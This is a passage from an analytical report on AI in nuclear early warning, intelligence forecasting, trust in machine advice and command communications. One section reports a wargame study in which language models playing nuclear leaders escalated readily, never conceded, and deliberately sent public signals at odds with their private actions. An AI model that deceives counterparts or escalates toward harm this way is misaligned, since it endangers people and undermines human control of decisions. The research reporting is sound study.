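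As an invented example, suppose a warning system reports once a day whether an attack is under way. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once in 27 years. An alarm is then 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900, times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. The odds that an alarm is real are therefore 9,900 times the odds of an attack before the alarm.

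On a calm day the chance of an attack might be one in a million. The alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900, to roughly 1 to 100, so it is about 1 per cent likely to be real. In a severe crisis the chance might already be 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. The same alarm then raises the odds to 100 to 1, so it is about 99 per cent likely to be real.

An alarm from a second sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds of an attack by another 9,900 if the two sensors' errors are independent. On the calm day, that raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. But if 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only about 98, and the probability rises to about 49 per cent.

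| Evidence | Calm day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 99% |
| One alarm, with an independent second sensor silent | 0.01% | 50% |
| Two alarms, errors independent | 99% | more than 99.99% |
| Two alarms, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 49% | 99.99% |

In the crisis, if a second sensor detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 99 to 50 per cent. The leader in the earlier example of a country with vulnerable forces, whose launch threshold is 71 per cent, would therefore launch on the first alarm alone but wait after checking the second sensor.

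If AI made the single sensor's false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm on a calm day would be about 9 per cent likely to be real instead of 1 per cent. Both probabilities are too low for any sensible leader to launch. The greater benefit is having fewer false alarms, including during crises, when leaders are most likely to believe them.

The example also shows a problem with the confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit wants. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 99 per cent then means that the evidence is 99 times as likely in an attack as on an ordinary day. An alert with that score would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine on a real calm day, and a 50 per cent chance in the crisis. Developers can correct the score if they know the true chance of an attack on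 a given day, but nobody can measure that chance, and estimating it requires a political judgement about the adversary.

### Two sensors or two algorithms

Dual phenomenology relies on heat detectors and radars producing different errors. Sunlight on a cloud can trigger a false alarm on an infrared satellite without producing a radar track. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, but the moon's infrared signature does not resemble a rocket motor's. For errors like these, it is reasonable to assume that the two sensors fail independently, and the second sensor is extremely valuable.

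The assumption fails if the data from both sensors passes through the same faulty equipment. The simulated attack of 1979 could imitate every sensor because it entered a computer that processed the data from all of them. In 1980 the satellites and one set of coastal radars sent data directly to all four command posts, while the other warning sensors sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. Officers could therefore check NORAD's messages against some of the original data. After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to make this comparison under most conditions before alerting the bomber force, instead of acting on any indication of attack as it had previously instructed.

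Fusion software could weaken the check that comes from comparing satellite and radar data. If one model combines the data into a single score, an error in the model affects the whole assessment, and an officer who receives only the score cannot see whether the sensors disagree. The danger is smaller if officers can still see the separate readings and the readings reach command posts by separate routes. The software can then draw attention to a weak signal without replacing the comparison.

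Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should extend the principle to software. Under their "dual algorithm" approach, two AI systems with different designs, trained on different data, would check each other to guard against spoofing and unreliable models. This would catch some programming errors and quirks of training. But it would be a much weaker safeguard than a second sensor if both systems analysed the same satellite image, because neither could recover information the satellite had failed to collect.

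Two programs may also make the same mistakes because their developers share assumptions. Both teams would probably build their simulated attacks from similar intelligence about the adversary's missiles and plans. If half of one program's false alarms also set off the other, agreement between them on the calm day would give officers far more confidence in the warning than it should, because it would raise the probability of an attack only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

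The designers would also have to decide what happens when the programs disagree. If either program could trigger an alert, there would be more false alarms. If both had to agree, two independent programs that each caught 99 per cent of attacks would together catch about 98 per cent, and an attacker could suppress the alert by fooling either one. It would be better to give each sensor its own algorithm and its own route to the command posts, which would keep the physical evidence independent and make the software somewhat more independent too.

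### Scarce data, deception and new missiles

AI should be better at ruling out familiar false alarms than at confirming an attack, because developers have plenty of real data only on events that are not attacks. The early-warning system recorded thousands of detections in 1979 and 1980 alone, and decades of missile tests and space launches have followed. A model could learn a great deal from these about fires, reflections, falling debris and single missiles. But there is no real data on hundreds of missiles launched together, perhaps with jamming and attacks on the satellites at the same time. Developers would have to simulate such an attack, and Horowitz warns that training on simulations raises the risk of flaws in the algorithm.

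The same shortage limits testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system raises false alarms on no more than 1 in 10,000 days, engineers would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They can shorten the test by replaying old recordings, but these do not contain new kinds of fault. They can also simulate attacks to measure how often the model detects them, but a real enemy may attack in ways the developers did not imagine.

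Lin proposes several signs that a use of AI in nuclear forces carries less risk, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, a clear way to tell whether it was correct, and the ability to carry on if the AI fails. A program that checks sensors for faults during routine maintenance shows most of these signs. When a program assesses a possible attack in progress, the stakes are as high as they can be and people have very little time to review its output.

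An adversary may also try to spoof the sensors by feeding them false signals. Horowitz thinks early-warning algorithms might be vulnerable to spoofing by adversaries or third parties. A nuclear rival would rarely want to fake its own attack, since that might provoke a real one in return. It would have more reason to disguise a launch as something harmless, or to cause so many false alarms that operators stopped believing the system. A third party might fake an attack because it wanted two other countries to fight. Dual phenomenology makes all these deceptions harder, because the attacker has to fake or hide both the heat of a launch and a matching radar track.

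New missiles can also behave differently from the ones a model was trained on. An ordinary ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable arc once its motor stops, but a hypersonic glide vehicle can manoeuvre in flight, so a model trained on arcs may misjudge where it is going. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle on a system that can put weapons on a partial orbit, which would let them approach the United States from the south. Hays notes that the United States has closed the radars in Texas and Georgia that once watched for missiles from that direction. Without radar coverage there, dual phenomenology might fail however well software analysed the satellite data.

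The Pentagon is adding many smaller satellites to watch for such missiles. Today's main warning satellites have passed a strict certification process meant to ensure that they perform exactly as intended, but some of the new ones will not have. Hays asks how commanders should weigh lower-quality data from uncertified satellites, and how anyone could guarantee the safety of AI tools that combine it with the rest of the data, but nobody has published an answer.

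### Whether faster warning buys time to think

Horowitz suggests that faster detection would give leaders time to think. This assumes that developers can build effective early-warning algorithms. If they can, the extra time could in theory reduce the pressure to decide hastily after a false warning. Hays likewise suggests that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more people.

How much time software could save depends on how the warning time is used now. The National Security Archive says that the northern radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and that the infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. On those figures, radar could take ten minutes or more to confirm a satellite's report, and software cannot shorten that wait because the missile has to rise above the radar's horizon. If the forces then need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order, as McDonnell and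 colleagues estimate, a president who wants both confirmation and a launch before impact has between zero and ten minutes to decide.

AI could save time in the human assessment between the first detection and the call to the president. It could save much more if leaders came to trust the satellites alone, but they would then lose the second sensor's check against false alarms. In the crisis example, they would be acting on a 99 per cent probability of attack when waiting a few more minutes might have lowered it to 50 per cent.

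Trusted warning also makes launch on warning more attractive. According to the National Security Archive, the US Air Force was already planning in the late 1950s for missiles that it could launch within minutes. Infrared satellites gave much more warning in the 1970s, and by the end of that decade American war plans included an option to launch while under attack. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, believed that this weakened an earlier safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already taken place. The policy would have been hard to adopt without early and credible warning, though the reason for adopting it may have been the growing threat that Soviet missiles posed to the silos.

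A government that never launches on warning cannot launch because of a false alarm. In the invented example, false alarms involving both sensors occur about once in a million days, which gives a chance of just under 2 per cent over fifty years. If better software led a government to adopt launch on warning, that government would take on some of this risk for the first time. If it already had the policy, the same software would make the policy safer by reducing false alarms.

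Commanders may also use the minutes saved to act sooner rather than to think longer. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to feed automated command systems as well as human analysts. Hays cautions that speeding up the process could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate the first report. As an example of the danger of having too little time to deliberate, he cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An adversary could also cancel out the time gained by deploying faster missiles or moving its submarines closer.

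Horowitz's argument is strongest for false alarms, because waiting tends to expose them. Six minutes into the 1979 alarm, satellites had not confirmed an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The 1980 and 1995 alarms were also found to be false within minutes, as more evidence came in. Extra time is most useful to leaders who are willing to wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack or rule it out.

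Leaders' willingness to wait depends heavily on what they would lose by waiting. Lin points out that a country without silo missiles would not need to launch on warning to keep missiles from being destroyed in their silos. If AI identified an attack two minutes sooner, its leaders would have two more minutes to think. In a country that still relied on vulnerable silos, the extra time would also make it easier to fire before the first warhead landed.

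## Judging an adversary's intentions, and how people use machine advice

Early warning starts when a missile is launched, so it gives leaders minutes at most. Strategic warning is based on signs, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to attack. It could give leaders hours or days, long enough to telephone the adversary or move forces out of danger. But it depends on what people intend to do, which radar can't track as it tracks a missile. Wohlstetter objected that no camera can photograph an intention, and his objection applies to software too.

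### Signs before a launch

Analysts look for departures from routine. Crews may fuel liquid-fuel missiles, which takes time and can bring tanker trucks to the launch site. Solid-fuel missiles need no fuelling, so they give less notice. Mobile launchers may disperse from their bases, and submarines may leave port in unusual numbers. Political leaders may move to bunkers. Military radio traffic may surge or stop, and eavesdroppers who cannot decode the messages can still see who is sending them and how often.

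The signs of a possible attack also appear in peacetime, so analysts need to know what is normal. Image-recognition software could count the vehicles at every known missile base in each new satellite photograph. Another program could compare these counts with those from earlier years and find, for instance, that launchers leave a certain base every March for an exercise. The hardest step is combining many such signs into one estimate of the adversary's intentions.

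Suppose, using invented figures, that a crisis has raised the chance that a rival is preparing to attack this week to 1 in 100. Intelligence then detects launchers leaving base, fuelling and heavy radio traffic. Each of these signs appears in 90 per cent of weeks when the rival is preparing to attack and in 5 per cent of other weeks. Software that treated the signs as independent would multiply the odds by 18 three times and put the chance of an attack at 98 per cent. But a large exercise would produce all three signs at once. If such exercises are the only other cause of these signs, the three together are only about 15 times as likely when the rival is preparing to attack as in other weeks, and the chance of an attack is 13 per cent. In the earlier example of vulnerable forces, a leader would strike first if the chance of an attack reached 71 per cent. That leader would attack on the first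 estimate and wait on the second.

The same method can also show that an attack is less likely. Suppose the rival's leaders would go to their bunkers before 90 per cent of attacks but in only 5 per cent of exercises. If they are still in their usual offices, the chance of an attack falls from 13 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But a rival that wanted surprise might keep its leaders in their offices. If it would do so before 60 per cent of attacks, their presence there lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent. The most reassuring evidence is therefore the absence of preparations that an attacker could not easily hide or skip.

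More data can also cause alarm. If software watches 1,000 indicators and each looks unusual on 1 per cent of days, about ten will look unusual on an average day. Someone who expects an attack can usually find a pattern in them. A government that disperses its missiles as a precaution also produces one of the signs its rival is looking for.

### Project RYaN

The Soviet Union tried to use a computer to forecast a nuclear attack in the 1980s. Project RYaN, named from the Russian initials for nuclear missile attack, began in 1981. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history, combining computer technology with human intelligence. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, document how the KGB and East German foreign intelligence worked together on it until 1989. The University of Maryland Digital Archive holds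 a November 1984 KGB catalogue of the signs of NATO preparations that Warsaw Pact services monitored. According to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, the KGB received funding for 300 new posts for this work.

The computer program came first, in 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) describes a special KGB unit that ran the program, called VRYAN. The program was meant to measure the balance of power objectively and to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that the Soviets might consider a pre-emptive attack. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's findings that the program used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it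 during the war scare of the early 1980s.

The officers abroad looked for preparations for an attack, which are evidence about *p*, the probability of an attack, while the program tracked relative strength, which has more to do with *W*, the loss from waiting if an attack is real. A country can fall behind its rival for years without the rival planning to attack. But a score showing the Soviet Union falling behind could raise Soviet leaders' estimate of *W* and make them more willing to strike, even if it contained no information about American plans.

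The officers' reports had a different fault. Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and headquarters then became alarmed and demanded more. Jones (2014) describes this cycle in *The Vicious Circle of Intelligence*, a title taken from Oleg Gordievsky, the spy who revealed the project's existence. If officers send alarming reports whether or not they see real danger, a report is as likely in peacetime as before an attack, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether an attack is coming. Moscow treated such reports as evidence, and no weighting of them by computer could have corrected that mistake.

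A CIA (1997) study concluded that the Soviet war scare was probably genuine, though some observers had dismissed it as propaganda. Unredacted infers from East German notes that RYaN made war more likely. The notes also suggest that East German and KGB officials worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" over the whole project. The record supports the narrower conclusion that RYaN fed Soviet leaders' fears for years, but that they did not attack and some of the people running it had doubts.

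A modern system would avoid some of these faults. Software that counts launchers in photographs would not exaggerate to please a superior, and it can record how often each sign has appeared without an attack following. But if developers trained it on reports like the ones Moscow demanded, it would repeat their exaggerations. People would still choose what to collect, and a government that fears a surprise attack will mostly collect evidence of an attack.

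### Launch prediction and pre-emption

American interest in forecasting launches goes together with interest in stopping them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical magazine article, traces the phrase "left of launch" to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. The phrase refers to whatever happens before a missile takes off, to the left of the launch on a timeline, and covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. A later Trump administration review made attack operations part of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

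Rhombus Power, which sells forecasts, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for an AI platform for strategic decisions. According to The New Republic, it has also tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. The New Republic doubts that this is good enough for decisions about nuclear war, but the figure is little evidence either way, because somebody who predicted every morning that no nuclear attack would happen that day would have been right every time since 1945. A useful score would count false alarms and missed events separately, for the kinds of predictions leaders would act on.

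The company's officials also gave Politico an example of reassurance. They said that during a confrontation between India and Pakistan they had identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation, and that this helped to calm the situation. This is weak evidence because it comes from the seller, but it is a good description of what strategic warning should do.

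The New Republic argues that such tools will make pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces easier. It gives no evidence that the United States has connected Rhombus's forecasts to a plan of attack, and a government that expects a launch can also call the other side or protect its own bombers. The argument is stronger as a claim about what the rival will believe. If a system can predict a launch from a particular site, its operator probably knows where the missile is, and the rival cannot know whether Washington would respond by calling or by attacking. A rival with only a few missiles, such as North Korea, has reason to fear losing them all before it can fire, which raises its *W*. A state with many missiles at sea has less to fear from such forecasts.

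### Language models as simulated leaders

Large language models could also summarise intelligence in a crisis or advise on how an adversary might respond. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three of them behaved when playing the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

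The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that were described only in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, an accident replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

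Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and strategic nuclear attack was threatened in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

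GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight in scenarios with a time limit, where it was far more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features. Even so, a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in a real crisis, which would have deadlines.

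The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much further it went than its opponent, and a big enough lead won the game. The games also had no human comparison group, so they cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that found the models it tested significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

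Payne's results are weak evidence about software that supports analysts, because the models in his games chose a country's moves, while such software finds launchers in photographs or summarises reports for a human reader. The closest the models came to analysis was predicting their opponent's move each turn. These predictions were often accurate, but they could fail badly when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Human analysts also make the mistake of expecting an adversary to act as it has before, and an adversary planning a surprise will try to encourage this.

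Payne still sees a use for such games. Models can play thousands of them, far more than human players could, and planners could use them to look for weaknesses in a deterrence arrangement. McDonnell and colleagues similarly suggest using AI simulations to train leaders and their staffs. The case for these games is persuasive if the aim is to find possibilities that planners have missed, such as a rival reading an accident as a deliberate attack. People can then judge whether the sequence is plausible. The case is much weaker if the aim is to estimate how likely a war is. More games would give a more precise picture of how the models behave, but would not make the models more like real leaders. Payne accepts that such tools first need checking against known patterns of human reasoning.

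### Different ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina (2025) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that AI systems may misread an adversary because countries mean different things by deterrence. Western deterrence relies mainly on threatening a response, but the Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" and includes active steps to hold an opponent back, in peacetime as well as war, by nuclear, conventional and informational means. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia also aims to keep adversaries unsure about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

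Suppose Russia moved nuclear missiles during a regional war to discourage NATO from intervening. Western software designed to treat such movements as a sign of imminent use might report that Russia was preparing to attack. NATO might then disperse its own aircraft, and Russian software might classify that as the aggression Moscow had been trying to prevent. This could happen even if every sensor and program worked as designed. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a deliberate step without realising that the other will see it as escalation.

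Zatsepina describes the argument as conceptual and makes no empirical claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. The 1980s provide some evidence for the first half of the argument. The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?* recounts that Australia's Office of National Assessments, like American intelligence, believed the Soviet Union had gained strategic superiority. According to the PFIAB report, Soviet leaders believed that the balance had turned against them and that an American first strike was becoming more likely. AI was not involved, but each side still misjudged how the other saw its own position.

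Whether AI would make such errors worse depends on its task. Software can recognise a fuel truck without a theory of deterrence, but it needs one to estimate why the truck is there. If a whole government relied on one such program, the same mistaken assumption could reach every office at once, whereas human analysts might disagree. On the other hand, analysts could ask a model trained on Russian military writing how Moscow would interpret a NATO exercise, though Payne's games suggest they should be cautious about the answer. In those games, GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, when Claude's private reasoning showed that the habit was often deliberate. Developers could test Zatsepina's argument by giving the same satellite data to systems built on Russian and Western doctrine and measuring how much their assessments differed.

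Zatsepina also rejects the stabilising case as a whole, arguing that it requires transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. Joint schemes, such as using AI to verify an arms treaty, do require these. But a government that uses AI privately to recognise that its rival is holding an exercise can benefit without the rival's cooperation, if it has good data and a tested program.

### Too much trust and too little

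An accurate assessment helps only if its recipient uses it well. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable. In strategic warning, automation bias could make a leader believe a false report of attack preparations, while algorithm aversion could make a leader dismiss a correct report that the preparations were only an exercise.

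*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

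People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. The differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Skill at the task mattered too. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every round right.

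Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. If we count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjust for differences such as practice scores, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

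Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds. If 44 per cent of these came with AI advice, as in the experiment overall, there were about 520 such rounds, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected advice that matched it.

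Neither experiment resembles a nuclear crisis. Participants had nothing at stake, and the AI was wrong far more often than a working military system would be. The AI's high error rate may make the results look too reassuring. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers would therefore be more likely to stop checking a warning system that had been right for years.

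During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Horowitz treats them as cases of automation bias, but that is only part of the explanation, because a crew that follows its organisation's procedures is not necessarily making a personal error of judgement. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. Training individual officers to be sceptical would therefore not be enough.

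The *Vincennes* incident is their example of the opposite error. In their account, the cruiser's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Petrov rejected his computer's output in 1983 and was right. No general instruction to trust or distrust the machine would have been correct in both cases.

### Hype periods and trust gaps

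Horowitz expects the balance between these errors to change as a technology matures. In an early hype period, people think the technology works better than it does. Armed forces may then rely on untested warning software, or take more risks in a crisis because they overestimate what their surveillance can detect. Accidents or disappointments then create a trust gap, in which people still doubt the technology even though it has improved. Horowitz cites the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones. In a nuclear crisis, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, people eventually reach calibration, trusting the technology about as much as it deserves.

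Horowitz considers the hype period the most dangerous for nuclear stability, and suggests that a small trust gap might even help guard against automation bias. The three stages are a conceptual model, and he acknowledges that some technologies skip the hype. A bigger problem is that people need to find out when the machine was right in order to calibrate their trust. A weather forecaster learns this every day, but an officer warned that a rival is preparing a nuclear attack may never learn whether the warning was true. If no attack comes, the warning may have been false or the rival may have changed its mind.

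Officers can, however, learn how well software recognises events that happen often. Missile tests and exercises take place every year, and governments announce many of them or can confirm them afterwards. Officers could use these events to check how often a program was right about whether a launcher had left its base or a crew had begun fuelling. They would then know how far to trust it on those points, even though nobody could measure how well it predicted nuclear war.

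### "Fuelling" or "preparing to launch"

The wording of a machine's report should reflect this difference. Suppose a satellite photographs tanker trucks beside a missile. Software could label the scene "fuelling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst can check "fuelling" against the photograph, and another satellite can confirm it. "Preparing to launch" is a claim about the future that no sensor can confirm. It also leaves out the possibility that the crew is practising, preparing a test flight, or getting ready to retaliate because it fears an attack.

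Fuelling, like a missile alarm, is more worrying in a crisis. With the invented figures used earlier for the three signs, fuelling alone would raise the chance of an attack to 15 per cent in the crisis, but only to about 0.02 per cent in a calm week when the chance started at 1 in 100,000. The label "preparing to launch" sounds equally serious in both cases. If the software has already taken the crisis into account in choosing that label, a leader may count the crisis a second time when judging the warning.

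The plainer label also reduces the danger Zatsepina describes, because people can agree that a missile is being fuelled without a theory of Russian or American deterrence. A good report might state that software had detected fuelling at two of six launch sites, that one satellite had seen it, that the same units had done this during an exercise in March, and that nothing had changed at the submarine bases. Analysts who thought an attack was coming could add that judgement separately, under their own names and with their reasons.

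None of these experiments compared the two labels, but Kahn and colleagues found that wording can matter. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The matched public sample hardly responded to the difference. A statement of how well a system has performed may therefore help trained officers more than untrained political leaders, who would make the final decision.

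Plain labels leave people to decide what the fuelling means, and a frightened leader may assume the worst whatever the report calls it. With hours or days of strategic warning, officials usually have time to ask an analyst, request another photograph or call the other government.

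## Keeping leaders connected to their forces and to each other

A leader can wait for better evidence, or call the other government, only while communication links are working. Links that would survive an attack also lower *W*, the loss from waiting in the threshold model.

### How an order reaches the forces

On an ordinary day, an order would travel mostly over ground lines and satellites. AEHF satellites give commanders worldwide links that are hard to jam or intercept. Underground missile crews can receive the order by cable, satellite or radio, and bomber crews by satellite or radio.

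If an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground, officers in aircraft would take over. Hays traces this arrangement to the 1960s, when Strategic Air Command always kept a command aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air. Today's airborne command post is the Navy's E-6B Mercury, which carries a general or admiral and a battle staff of about 20. Its crew can send launch commands directly to missiles in their silos. A larger aircraft, the E-4B, would carry the president or the defence secretary.

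The E-6B also relays orders to submarines at very low frequency (VLF), between 3 and 30 kilohertz. Radio waves at these frequencies are 10 to 100 kilometres long, so the aircraft has to trail such a long wire. The signal carries very little data, but enough for a short coded order. To reply, a submarine would have to raise an antenna and transmit at a higher frequency, which could reveal its position, so the sender may never learn whether the order arrived.

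CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes two layers in this system. The "thick line" handles daily business and crisis management. The "thin line" is a smaller set of links that should still work after a nuclear attack.

### What could cut the links

A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Jamming does no lasting damage, so an enemy might start it early in a conventional war.

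A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage unprotected electronics across a whole region. Nuclear explosions also knock electrons off atoms in the upper atmosphere, and radio signals passing through may then flicker, an effect called scintillation, or disappear for a time. An undamaged satellite could therefore be temporarily unable to communicate with the ground.

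China and Russia are also testing and deploying weapons against satellites, including missiles fired from the ground and spacecraft that can approach others in orbit. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the main US missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets".

| Link | Forces it reaches | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ground lines | Silos, air bases, command centres | Bombing, sabotage, electromagnetic pulse |
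| Satellites | Silos, bombers, submarines with an antenna raised | Anti-satellite weapons, jamming, scintillation |
| Airborne command posts | Silos, bombers, other command posts | Attacks on air bases and tanker aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles |
| VLF relay aircraft | Submerged submarines | The same threats as other command aircraft |

Several links could fail together. Many command sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so a few explosions could damage many of them. An enemy could also cut nuclear links without meaning to. Hays points out that AEHF has mostly carried conventional military traffic, which gives an enemy in a conventional war a reason to attack it. The president would then have to guess whether the attack was meant to hamper conventional forces or to prepare for a nuclear strike.

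### Launching early or handing over authority

A president who expects to lose contact with the forces within minutes has a reason to order a launch while the links still work, even if the missiles would survive an attack. Strategists use "decapitation" to mean an attack on a country's leaders and their means of command. *Report Release Webinar* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, warns that the threat of nuclear decapitation is growing as Russia and China cooperate more closely.

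The alternative is to let somebody else give the order. If the ground centres stop working, the senior officer aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. British prime ministers write letters telling the captains of their missile submarines what to do if all communications fail. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines have similar orders. The Soviet Perimeter system was another way to make retaliation possible after the leaders were dead.

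Delegation reduces the pressure to launch early and gives an enemy less reason to attack the capital. But it leaves the decision to people who may know very little about what has happened. A captain who hears nothing has to judge whether the country has been destroyed or an antenna has broken. More resilient links would reduce the need to delegate, and better diagnosis of failures would make delegation less dangerous.

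### Diagnosing and repairing a network

AI could start by working out why a link had failed. A jammer usually raises background noise, while a broken transmitter does not. Scintillation affects all signals that cross the same part of the sky. A model trained on examples of each could identify the most likely cause within seconds. *JamShield* (2025) describes a machine-learning system that detects Wi-Fi jamming. Its developers tested it in an 80-square-metre area with three computers, two smartphones, a wireless access point and a radio programmed to jam in several ways.

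If the cause is jamming, the radio can change how it transmits. Military radios already use frequency hopping, switching channels in a sequence the enemy does not know. They can also change the waveform, the pattern that encodes the data, for example by sending more slowly so the receiver can pick the message out of the noise. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) had a transmitter and receiver learn to adjust their power, encoding and channel without knowing the jammer's strategy in advance. The pair kept up high data rates as the jammer changed its behaviour.

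When no setting gets the message through, it has to go by another route. Hruby and Miller envisage software that monitors the whole network and picks the best path at each moment, creating new paths if necessary. If a satellite link failed, the software might send an order by cable to a ground station, by high-frequency radio to an E-6B, and by VLF to a submarine.

AI could also help restore a damaged network. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of an enemy disabling part of a satellite constellation. Software could find military, commercial or allied satellites to replace the lost ones and connect to them as quickly as possible. Swarms of very small satellites might also move into position to provide a lost service.

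The main advantage is speed, since human operators could not trace and repair so many failures within minutes. But Hays warns that software could reroute messages in a way that accidentally leaves out key decision-makers. Suppose the link to the president's aircraft is slow, while a general's aircraft has fast links to the forces. A program that had learned to minimise delay might connect the general and leave out the president. In practice, some of the president's authority would then pass to the general without anyone deciding this. Engineers could write a fixed rule that certain people must be on every call, but the network would have to wait whenever it could not reach them.

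An enemy also has more reason to attack commercial stand-in satellites if they might carry nuclear orders. Software can only use links that still exist. It may find the fastest path to an E-6B, but the message still needs a working VLF transmitter to reach a submarine that stays deep.

Hruby and Miller argue that automatic rerouting would slow escalation. Under American and Russian doctrine, an attack on critical infrastructure could trigger a nuclear response, but a government whose network recovered quickly might treat the damage as manageable. The argument is persuasive for limited or unintended damage, if the government's leaders know the network has recovered. But an enemy might attack communications more readily if it expected a mild response.

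### A radio that learns to avoid a jammer

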